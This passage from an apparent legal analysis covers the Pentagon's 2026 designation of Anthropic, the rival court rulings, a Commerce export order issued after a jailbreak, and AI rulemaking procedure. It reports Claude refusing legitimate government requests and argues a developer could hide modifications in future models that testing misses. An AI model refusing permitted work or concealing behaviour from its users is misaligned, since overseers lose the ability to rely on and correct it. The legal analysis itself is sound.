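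The treatment of less intrusive measures shows most clearly how the duty to give reasons works. Hegseth had stated in writing that no such measures were available. But nobody had recorded what measures the Pentagon considered, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. An obvious alternative was to end the contracts in the ordinary way, with the help Amodei had offered. The government's lawyers answered that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracting with excluded companies. She did not cite *Chenery*, though the *Chenery* rule excludes this kind of after-the-fact argument by the government's lawyers.

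Another procedural error was that Michael assessed the risk himself, while he was negotiating the contract, although the regulation assigns the task to the under secretary for intelligence. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved such assessments to his office, but the Pentagon had not shown that it had amended the regulation. The rule keeps the assessment separate from the bargaining, which matters because an official in a difficult negotiation has an obvious reason to see the other side as hostile. The government called its procedural errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because a fuller assessment might have changed Hegseth's mind.

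The government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that it cannot do this. According to that evidence, a deployed model does not change, the company has no access to it, and a new version reaches military systems only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. A week later Michael made a second declaration that omitted the claim. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and relied on the possibility that Anthropic might hide something in a future model.

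Michael had mentioned hidden modifications in his original memo, so that reason was not entirely new. But the main reason had failed, and the secondary one applied to any AI company. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from other AI companies only in having asked questions and publicly defended its refusal.

The judge found three of the failings listed in *State Farm*. The explanation was implausible, it ran counter to the evidence, and Hegseth had probably not considered an important part of the problem. She also found signs of pretext, relying on *Department of Commerce*. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision that allows officials to favour an outcome before the formal process begins. In that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering, whereas Michael's memo was ready after one business day. Every document supporting the designation was dated after Hegseth's post,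 except a contractor's preliminary report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the claimed risks.

*Fox* would probably have led to the same result, although Lin did not rely on it. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for classified work before finding it an unacceptable threat. Such a reversal calls for an explanation of what the earlier vetting had missed or what had changed. Michael's explanation was largely that the company had become difficult to negotiate with.

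Lin looked beyond the administrative record, using a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, as technical background and Michael's email of 4 March as evidence of bad faith. The government had similarly added Michael's two later declarations to its own record. It also relied on a leaked memo in which Amodei criticised the Pentagon, but its own index dated the news report of that leak to 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed. Lin wrote that she did not need either of Anthropic's additions to reach her conclusions. An appeals court with a stricter view of the record could disregard them and still have the memo and its date.

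Lin also ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds, holding that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. If Michael had sent Anthropic his analysis first, the company could have corrected his mistake about remote access before Hegseth relied on it. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

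### Why Lin cancelled the designation

A court that finds an agency action unlawful usually sends it back to the agency. The parties often dispute whether the court should also cancel the action, which lawyers call vacatur, or leave it in force while the agency tries again. The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force. Its lawyer, James Harlow, predicted at the July hearing that the Pentagon would correct any deficiencies and reach the same decision.

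The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, weighs the seriousness of an agency's errors against the disruption that vacating its decision would cause. In 2012 it left a flawed environmental decision in force partly because cancelling it risked blackouts. Lin saw no comparable danger. Her preliminary injunction had been in place for five months, and the government had identified no harm from it.

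The errors were also more than procedural. In several cases about groups designated as foreign terrorist organisations, and in one decided that August about the Chinese company Hesai, the appeals court in Washington had found only procedural faults and left the designations in force. Here, better procedure would not have made the boycott lawful, because Hegseth had no power to order it. Nor would it have justified the section 3252 designation, since on Lin's reading of the statute an open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage.

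Her separate order on relief followed this distinction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She cancelled the designation and sent it back to the Pentagon, but cancelled the boycott without sending it back. She also issued a permanent injunction, because cancellation alone would not stop agencies from resuming the president's directive. In theory the Pentagon could designate Anthropic again. Mongan told Lin he did not object to sending the matter back but saw no lawful way for the Pentagon to reach the same result.

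### The government's case

Harlow's best argument to Lin was that the military can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but cannot do this with a frontier model. The developer understands the model better than any customer does, and each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction the customer does not know about. If so, the Pentagon needs to trust its AI suppliers in a way it does not need to trust a rifle manufacturer.

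Harlow said that Anthropic had given the Pentagon specific grounds for distrust: it had refused the contract clause, one of its executives had asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in a current operation, and in 2025 Claude had refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits. Deciding whether a supplier might one day betray the military requires a prediction, and judges usually defer to the officials who will be responsible if it is wrong.

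Lin had an answer to each incident. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to resolve the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. The proposed telephone call was an offer to relax the limits in particular cases. Even so, the argument about opacity is stronger than her treatment of it suggests. She relied heavily on the Pentagon's testing, but testing might miss a behaviour that a developer had hidden on purpose. A developer's strong moral convictions are also weak evidence of what it might hide.

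Courts can sometimes uphold a decision that rests on one sound reason and one bad one, if the agency would have acted on the sound reason alone. The government's own conduct undermines that defense here. Two days after Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat, he was hoping to sign a contract with it. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Officials who truly feared a hidden flaw in the next version of Claude would have had little reason to do either.

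Others objected that the court was interfering with military decisions. Michael called the March injunction a "disgrace" and said it would disrupt Hegseth's ability to conduct operations "with the partners it chooses", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington raised a similar concern in April. It was reluctant to impose "judicial management" on how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another statute.

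This criticism has some force. Few companies make frontier models, so the Pentagon cannot easily replace one. A supplier that publicises its objections also creates evidence that any later penalty was retaliation, and officials who expect a lawsuit may accept terms they would otherwise have refused. But the ruling protects Anthropic only from penalties that reach beyond the contract. It does not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's terms or let Anthropic decide how the military uses Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the penalties were announced. The company estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. The threat of such losses gives the government considerable leverage over any supplier that disagrees with it.

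### The appeal and the Pentagon's freedom to stop buying

The government was expected to appeal the August judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The Justice Department did not immediately answer FedScoop's questions about its plans (*Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The department had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case to wait for the ruling in Washington. That appeal was still open in October.

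The lawsuit made the government put its file on the public docket, where Anthropic could answer it. As a result, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle and stopped defending a boycott that had frightened companies with no military connection to Anthropic. Requiring reasons did not keep Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Lin had said in March that the Pentagon could lawfully switch suppliers, and Harlow told her in July that it would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. An ordinary decision to stop buying would have needed far less justification than a finding that an American company was a potential saboteur, and the Pentagon could have given the simple reason that Anthropic would not accept its terms.

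## When national security displaces procedure

Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's reasons because the APA governed most of the case before her. Congress has exempted many security decisions from parts of the APA and has given others their own form of review. On 3 March 2026, the day he designated Anthropic under section 3252, Hegseth also excluded Claude under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge that decision in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost in September. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models under an export control law that bars APA review.

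### Exemptions and special routes to court

Section 553(a)(1) of Title 5 exempts "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States" from the APA's rulemaking requirements, including the duty to publish a proposal and answer comments. The exemption does not remove judicial review, so a company harmed by the final rule can still argue that the agency's explanation is arbitrary.

Courts require more than a connection with other countries before they apply the foreign affairs exemption. In 2018 the Trump administration claimed it for a rule denying asylum to people who crossed the Mexican border outside official ports of entry. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because the government had not shown that taking comments would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". Under that test, Commerce might be able to skip comments on a rule that kept a frontier model from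 a foreign army during delicate negotiations. It would have a much weaker case for skipping them on a rule that set safety tests for every American developer.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a far broader exemption. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts what Commerce does under the Act from most of the APA, including the whole chapter on judicial review. Congress made some exceptions, requiring Commerce to offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty and to take comments when it identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" to control. But Commerce tells individual companies by letter that they now need an export licence, without a hearing or comment period.

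That company can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that Commerce had no power to act. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried the second argument after Commerce restricted its access to American goods over allegations of forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit found that Esquel was unlikely to succeed, because a challenger in this position must show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

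Congress can also keep judicial review but assign it to a particular court. A supplier excluded under the 2018 procurement act has 60 days to file a petition in the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the exclusion. The court applies much the same tests as it would under the APA, based on the agency's record. The government may show the court classified material that the supplier never sees.

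### Deference and secret evidence

Even when courts have full power to review a decision, they defer more to officials on security. The usual starting point is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost a labouring job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not second-guess the denial. Granting a clearance requires predicting what a person might do, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to do that.

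Classified evidence puts a company at a further disadvantage, since it cannot correct mistakes in a document it has not read. The D.C. Circuit has set some limits on this secrecy. In 2001 it held that the State Department must normally give an organisation notice and the unclassified part of the evidence before designating it as a terrorist group, unless the department shows a particular need to wait. In 2014 it extended similar protection to Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon.

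### What section 4713 requires

Hegseth used section 4713 of Title 41. Under that provision, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the head of an agency may bar a supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for its work, only after finding in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 requires much the same findings.

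The agency head must normally notify the supplier beforehand and let it respond. But the statute lets the agency temporarily delay these steps if an urgent security interest requires immediate action, and the agency must then give notice "as soon as practicable".

Hegseth used the urgent route. Anthropic learned of the exclusion on 4 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The determination is dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that it did not receive the document until 19 March. Michael's four-page memo arrived the same day. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

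The court declined in April to suspend the exclusion, describing the threat to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### Why the majority upheld the exclusion

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

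Anthropic replied that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Lin had found this nearly decisive. Katsas thought it did not address the danger, because the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. He wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", in a passage Reuters quoted.

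Katsas's concern about refusals is real, and Lin gave it little weight. Nobody can test a model on every request a soldier might make. But the concern does not fit the Pentagon's conduct very well. The two limits that Hegseth wanted removed were contract terms, while the refusals came from training. If Amodei had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause on 27 February, the Pentagon would have kept the same model and its trained refusals. The clause would have given the Pentagon stronger grounds to insist that Anthropic remove refusals, but it would not have made Claude predictable.

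The majority was also generous about alternatives, holding that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every way each contractor used Claude. That reason is sensible, but it is less clear that Hegseth gave it at the time, as *Chenery* requires, because Lin had found no record that the Pentagon considered any alternative for the parallel designation.

The majority's free speech analysis relied mainly on the order of events, as an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. Negotiations also continued after Amodei's January essay on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused the clause. Katsas therefore held that the refusal had caused the exclusion, and that pungent language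 in Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether government action is lawful.

The chronology is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the Pentagon. It cannot separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the publicity around it, because Amodei made the refusal public on 26 February and Hegseth acted the next day. In his memo, Michael had counted the company's increasingly hostile statements in the press as part of the risk.

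### Notice after the decision

Anthropic argued that no emergency had justified skipping advance notice. It had some support for this, since the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and Michael was still trying to agree a contract on the day the notice arrived. The majority did not need to settle the point, because it held that any breach of the statute was harmless given that Anthropic had since seen the supporting material, answered it and failed to change Hegseth's mind. It also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear from the company afterwards.

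A company's response can still influence an official who has not yet committed himself to a decision. Hegseth had told the public on 27 February that his decision was "final", and by June he was defending it in two courts. His refusal to reconsider is weak evidence of what he would have done with the same information in February. The majority's approach also gives agencies a reason to skip notice, since a later refusal to reconsider can help show that the omission did no harm.

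The same court had dealt with a similar fault a month earlier. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, sued over the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company. The court faulted the Pentagon for giving Hesai no advance notice and sent the decision back for reconsideration, but left the listing in force in the meantime.

In practice the two companies ended up in similar positions. Hesai won a chance to respond while the restriction continued, and Anthropic had already had that chance. But under the Hesai ruling the Pentagon had broken a rule and had to decide again, while the Anthropic ruling left it nothing to correct.

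### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute alone, so she did not reach the free speech claim. The disagreement was about the word "manipulate" in section 4713. That section defines supply chain risk by listing what "any person" might do to a product: sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data out of it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The act must also be one that would, among other things, "deny" or "disrupt" the product's function.

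The majority read "manipulate" in a neutral dictionary sense, to arrange or control something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse a request manipulates the product and denies a function, even if its motives are good.

Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", Henderson took it to mean other deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and she found support for this reading in the legislative history. Openly enforcing a contract term is neither subversive nor deceptive. She had signalled her view at the May hearing, where she saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

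Each reading has textual support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and a person can extract data without malice, which supports the majority's reading. Henderson has the stronger argument about consequences. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition they all manipulate their products. The word "risk" then does little to distinguish one supplier from another. The real limits on the Pentagon are the findings that its action is necessary and that no milder alternative exists, and the majority deferred to the Pentagon on both.

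CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint. CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes Henderson's warning that a contractor now poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation.

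### Why the two courts disagreed

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and route | 10 U.S.C. 3252, with review under the APA | 41 U.S.C. 4713, with a petition straight to the appeals court |
| Definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
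| Does an open refusal count? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Record | Michael's memo, plus evidence from outside the file; the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off had collapsed | Michael's memo, Claude's trained refusals, future versions and the dispute over a military operation |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that officials had considered any | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a clean break |
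| Deference | Little, because the Pentagon's reasons had shifted | "More deference" on assessments of national security |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it before the decision | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Cause of the exclusion | Retaliation for protected speech | Refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation and contractor boycott cancelled | Exclusion remains in force |

The courts reached different conclusions on whether Congress had authorised a designation because they applied different statutory definitions. It is hard to describe an American supplier arguing openly about its contract as "an adversary" seeking to "subvert" a system, but the other definition is much broader, covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Katsas himself said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the narrower definition.

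Differences in statutory wording explain less of the rest of the table, because both statutes require a finding that milder measures are not reasonably available and the same Constitution applies in both courts. The judges disagreed about how closely to question the Pentagon on alternatives, notice and retaliation. Lin read the posts, the memo and the abandoned claims as evidence of what officials were really doing. Katsas treated the posts as rhetoric, looked for a rational security concern in the file, and found one.

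The two rulings can be in effect at the same time. Other agencies cannot enforce the president's ban, and contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. But the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, so Anthropic's victory in California did not reopen the military market.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's definition gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he justified the urgent route in "a single conclusory sentence". It repeats its free speech claim and, relying on the terrorism cases, argues that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations.

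That comparison is legally fair, since the 2001 ruling requires officials to make a specific showing before they can skip advance notice. It is less striking in practice, because the groups that won those cases generally stayed on the list while the State Department reconsidered.

Outside commentary has favoured Anthropic. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements described a different kind of threat. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings by its panels in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

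### The June 2026 order on foreign users

Anthropic got an administrative record and a ruling on its exclusion by the Pentagon. But Commerce used export control powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and section 4821 made most of that process unavailable.

On a Friday in mid-June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export restrictions, which barred the company from offering them to foreign nationals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that this could in theory include Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

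Officials acted on evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that Fable 5 would supply information about websites' security weaknesses when pointed at them. The method was narrow and did not unlock the model generally. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such information helps defenders far more than attackers. Dozens of other security leaders objected, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

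There is a case for what Commerce did. If a public model can help people break into computer systems, a month of public comment would leave the weakness open and advertise it. But the ordinary APA already provides for emergencies. An agency can skip public comment for good cause and publish a short explanation, which a court can review later. The urgency of the threat justifies acting first, but it does not justify excusing Commerce from ever having to say whether it weighed the benefit to defenders. Failing to weigh that benefit would count as a failure to consider an important aspect of the problem under *State Farm*.

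Commerce had offered no public legal explanation for the controls when Cato published its criticism. The department lifted them on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, which left nothing for a court to set aside.

### Four tests of lawful government

Cato judged the order against publicity, prospectivity and legality, three common requirements of the rule of law. It also applied generality, the principle that officials should treat like cases alike.

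Publicity means people can find out what rules apply to them. Anthropic had the letter, but its customers and competitors depended on the company to tell them about the order, since the government did not announce it. Commerce had done much the same in 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter to stop selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and investors learned of it from Nvidia's filing. Secrecy may be defensible while officials investigate a flaw, but it is hard to justify once millions of people have lost access to a product.

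The order did not punish Anthropic for anything it had done before the letter came, so it was prospective in the narrowest sense. But prospectivity also requires that people be able to plan around a rule. A few scholars had warned that export law might one day cover access to models, and Anthropic had repeatedly discussed cyber risks with officials, yet it released Fable 5 without knowing that a single jailbreak could take the model off the market. Other developers still do not know what kind of flaw would be enough to trigger such an order.

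The most serious doubt is about legality. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, in a *Just Security* article that Cato quotes, argue that export controls suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fit poorly with a system that produces new answers for anonymous users. People who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers never receive the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. BIS advised in 2009 that selling remote computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no hardware or software. Commerce may have a good reply, perhaps that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology, but because of Section 4821 it may never have to give one under the APA.

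Generality would require similar action against other models with similar abilities, and Cato noted that Anthropic was not the only company offering advanced cyber capabilities. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so officials were not concerned about only one company. But the request left OpenAI in a very different legal position from Anthropic, which had received an order under a statute that makes wilful violations a crime.

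## Notice and public comment

The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI each applied to a single company. To require every developer to test its models before release, the government would ordinarily have to make a rule by following the steps in section 553 of the APA. Export controls and military functions are exempt, so officials have had little need to follow these steps for frontier models.

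### From proposal to final rule

The notice that opens a rulemaking must identify the legal authority for it and give either the rule's proposed terms or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". The Act sets no minimum period for comments, but a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases.

Section 553 does not mention the agency's evidence. The D.C. Circuit filled that gap in 1973, in a case about emission limits for cement plants. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the limits on plant tests, but manufacturers got the details too late to criticise them during the comment period. The court held that an agency may not base a rule on critical data that only the agency has seen. Agencies now normally publish the studies behind a proposal.

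An agency must answer significant comments, meaning those that would require a change in the rule if they were correct. If it answers poorly, a court can block the whole rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the EPA had imposed pollution controls on 23 states after working out which controls were cost-effective for the group. Commenters asked whether the same controls would make sense if some states dropped out, and lawsuits later removed 12 states from the plan. The Supreme Court suspended the plan because the EPA had not given a reasoned answer.

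The agency publishes the final rule with its statement of basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

### How far a rule can change

Courts ask whether a final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that an interested person could reasonably have foreseen it. This test lets an agency change its proposal in response to comments, but limits the changes so that people know what to comment on.

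In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed extending wage protections to some home-care workers and then decided against it. The Supreme Court accepted this, because anyone reading a proposal can foresee that the agency might drop it. In 1985, an appeals court ruled against the Agriculture Department, which had proposed new limits on sugary foods in a nutrition programme for mothers and young children but would still have allowed chocolate milk. Dozens of commenters objected to the milk, and the final rule excluded it. The court made the department take comments again, because the chocolate industry had no reason to defend a product that the proposal left alone.

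Courts generally may not require further steps. In the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear waste when it licensed reactors. It held a hearing but did not allow cross-examination, and the D.C. Circuit threw out part of the rule because it thought the procedure inadequate. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that courts generally cannot demand more procedure than section 553 requires, though agencies may choose to provide more. A judge therefore could not make Commerce hold a hearing at which outside experts questioned AI developers, or have an independent laboratory repeat the department's tests, though Congress could require both.

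*Vermont Yankee* also casts doubt on the 1973 disclosure doctrine, which has little basis in the text of section 553. Brett Kavanaugh made this point as an appeals judge in 2008, in a case where the majority ordered the Federal Communications Commission to release studies it had partly blacked out. He now sits on the Supreme Court, and if a majority there adopted this view, an agency might be able to propose an AI rule without publishing the test results behind it.

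### Good cause and interim final rules

An agency can skip notice and comment when it has good cause. Comment may be impracticable in an emergency and unnecessary for a trivial correction. It is contrary to the public interest when announcing a rule in advance would do harm, for example by prompting companies to raise prices before a price control begins.

The D.C. Circuit has read these grounds narrowly. In 2004 it accepted good cause for post-September 11 rules that let the aviation authorities revoke pilots' licences for security reasons. In 2012 it rejected an EPA rule that let an engine maker keep selling truck engines that broke pollution limits if it paid penalties, because rescuing one company from its own choices was not an emergency. In 2014 the court said it would not defer to an agency's view of whether good cause existed.

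An agency that claims good cause often issues an interim final rule, a type of rule the APA does not mention. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld the procedure behind final rules that had begun this way, because the interim versions had contained everything a proposal must contain and the agencies had taken comments before issuing the final rules. The Court refused to ask whether officials had kept an open mind. This test is lenient, since an agency that has already put a rule into effect has a reason to defend it.

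The Trump administration has tried to use the good-cause exception more widely. In April 2025 the president told agencies to rely on it, where the law allowed, to repeal rules they considered unlawful, without taking comments first. That September the Transportation Department issued an interim final rule that sharply restricted commercial driving licences for noncitizens. The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule in November, finding among other things that the department had probably not explained how it would make roads safer. After reviewing the comments, the department issued a final version in February 2026.

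An agency regulating AI would have the strongest case for good cause to skip notice and comment if it had evidence of a specific danger, such as criminals already using a released model to break into hospital computer systems. The general speed of AI progress is a much weaker ground, because if it were enough, the agency would never have to take comments.

### A hypothetical testing threshold

Suppose Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to require safety testing. Commerce proposes that any model scoring at least 60 out of 100 on a particular hacking benchmark must undergo 30 days of government testing before release.

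Commerce would have to justify setting the threshold at 60. Its best evidence might be a trial in which only models scoring above 60 broke into a simulated company network. Under the 1973 doctrine, it would have to publish the trial's method and results so that others could check whether they supported that threshold.

Commerce could not publish everything. Developers could train their models on the benchmark's questions if Commerce released them, and some questions might help attackers. Companies may have supplied scores for unreleased models, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. Intelligence reports on how foreign hackers use AI would be classified. Commerce could instead describe the types of question, release a few retired ones and publish the scores without company names. Courts generally accept such substitutes if they give commenters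 enough information to criticise.

Public comments could improve this proposal. A developer might show that one model scores 48 with a single attempt at each question and 66 with ten, which would force Commerce to specify the test conditions. Researchers might show that a user can raise a model's score by 15 points with a little further training, so that a model released with a score of 50 soon passes the threshold. A security firm might ask for an exemption for models that only vetted defenders can use. Commerce would have to answer all three, but it could respond very briefly to a comment that only asserted that the rule would harm innovation.

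The logical-outgrowth test would then limit what Commerce could do in response:

| Change in the final rule | Would Commerce need a new proposal? |
|---|---|
| The threshold rises from 60 to 70 after criticism of the trial | Probably not |
| Models for vetted defenders become exempt | Probably not, especially if the proposal asked about exemptions |
| A limit on training compute replaces the benchmark | Probably, unless the proposal raised it as an alternative |
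| Testing also covers models that a company uses only internally | Almost certainly |

The benchmark may be out of date before Commerce finishes the rule. Suppose that by then every new model scores above 90, including small ones that nobody considers dangerous. A comment pointing this out would be significant because the score would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. If Commerce kept the threshold anyway, its explanation would run counter to the evidence, one of the failings listed in *State Farm*. If it switched to a harder benchmark, it would be relying on data that nobody had been able to examine, so it would probably have to publish that data and take a second, shorter round of comments. An interim final rule would be quicker, but a court might reasonably doubt an emergency that Commerce could have predicted from the start.

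Commerce could reduce the problem by proposing a rule that defines the dangerous ability, such as breaking into a defended network without human help, and sets out how Commerce would choose and replace the tests for it. Commenters would then argue about the method once, and each new test would raise a narrower question. But a vague method would leave developers unsure which models the rule covered, and a new test that greatly changed the coverage might itself be a new rule. Mark and Scher regard the administrative constraints on rulemaking as one of the largest obstacles to licensing AI models.

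### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest real case is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required licences to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. It also created the first export control on model weights, which covered the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) noted that the rule targeted frontier models as well as the computing power used to create them.

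BIS used an interim final rule that took effect at once, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and comments were due the same day. In a letter to Biden published by the trade association NFTC (2025), business groups immediately complained that BIS had neither issued a proposal nor consulted industry and academia. Under the export exemption, BIS had no legal duty to issue a proposal.

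The official BIS record (2025) lists 67 comments, compared with the 700,000 that the EPA had to process on fine particles. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents chip companies, filed its objections on 15 April, a month early, to give the new administration time to use them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Senate Republicans and European officials had also criticised the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). By contrast, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the rule as a way to limit China's access to chips, and asks the government to strengthen it.

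On 13 May, two days before comments closed, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Comments filed before the announcement might have influenced the decision, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had already expressed reservations about the rule at his confirmation hearing in February, before most of the comments arrived. The change of president and the approaching compliance date explain the timing better than anything in the comments.

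The press release did not repeal the rule. Under the APA, repealing a rule counts as making one, so an agency must ordinarily propose the repeal and take comments on it. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that suspending an EPA rule on methane leaks for even 90 days amounted to amending it. BIS could skip those steps, but it still had to publish a new rule to remove the old one from the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

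Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress, which can then cancel it. Commerce replied that the release only announced the start of a process, citing the appeals court decision that a letter from Federal Trade Commission staff was not final. GAO agreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), published on 12 May, that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, because Commerce had adopted it for everyone and had identified no process that might change it.

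Commerce also argued that the decision was an internal matter of enforcement priorities. GAO rejected this, partly because Commerce had said the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO distinguished the decision from a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, which had left people's legal duties unchanged. Commerce, by contrast, was treating an entire set of licensing duties as if they no longer existed.

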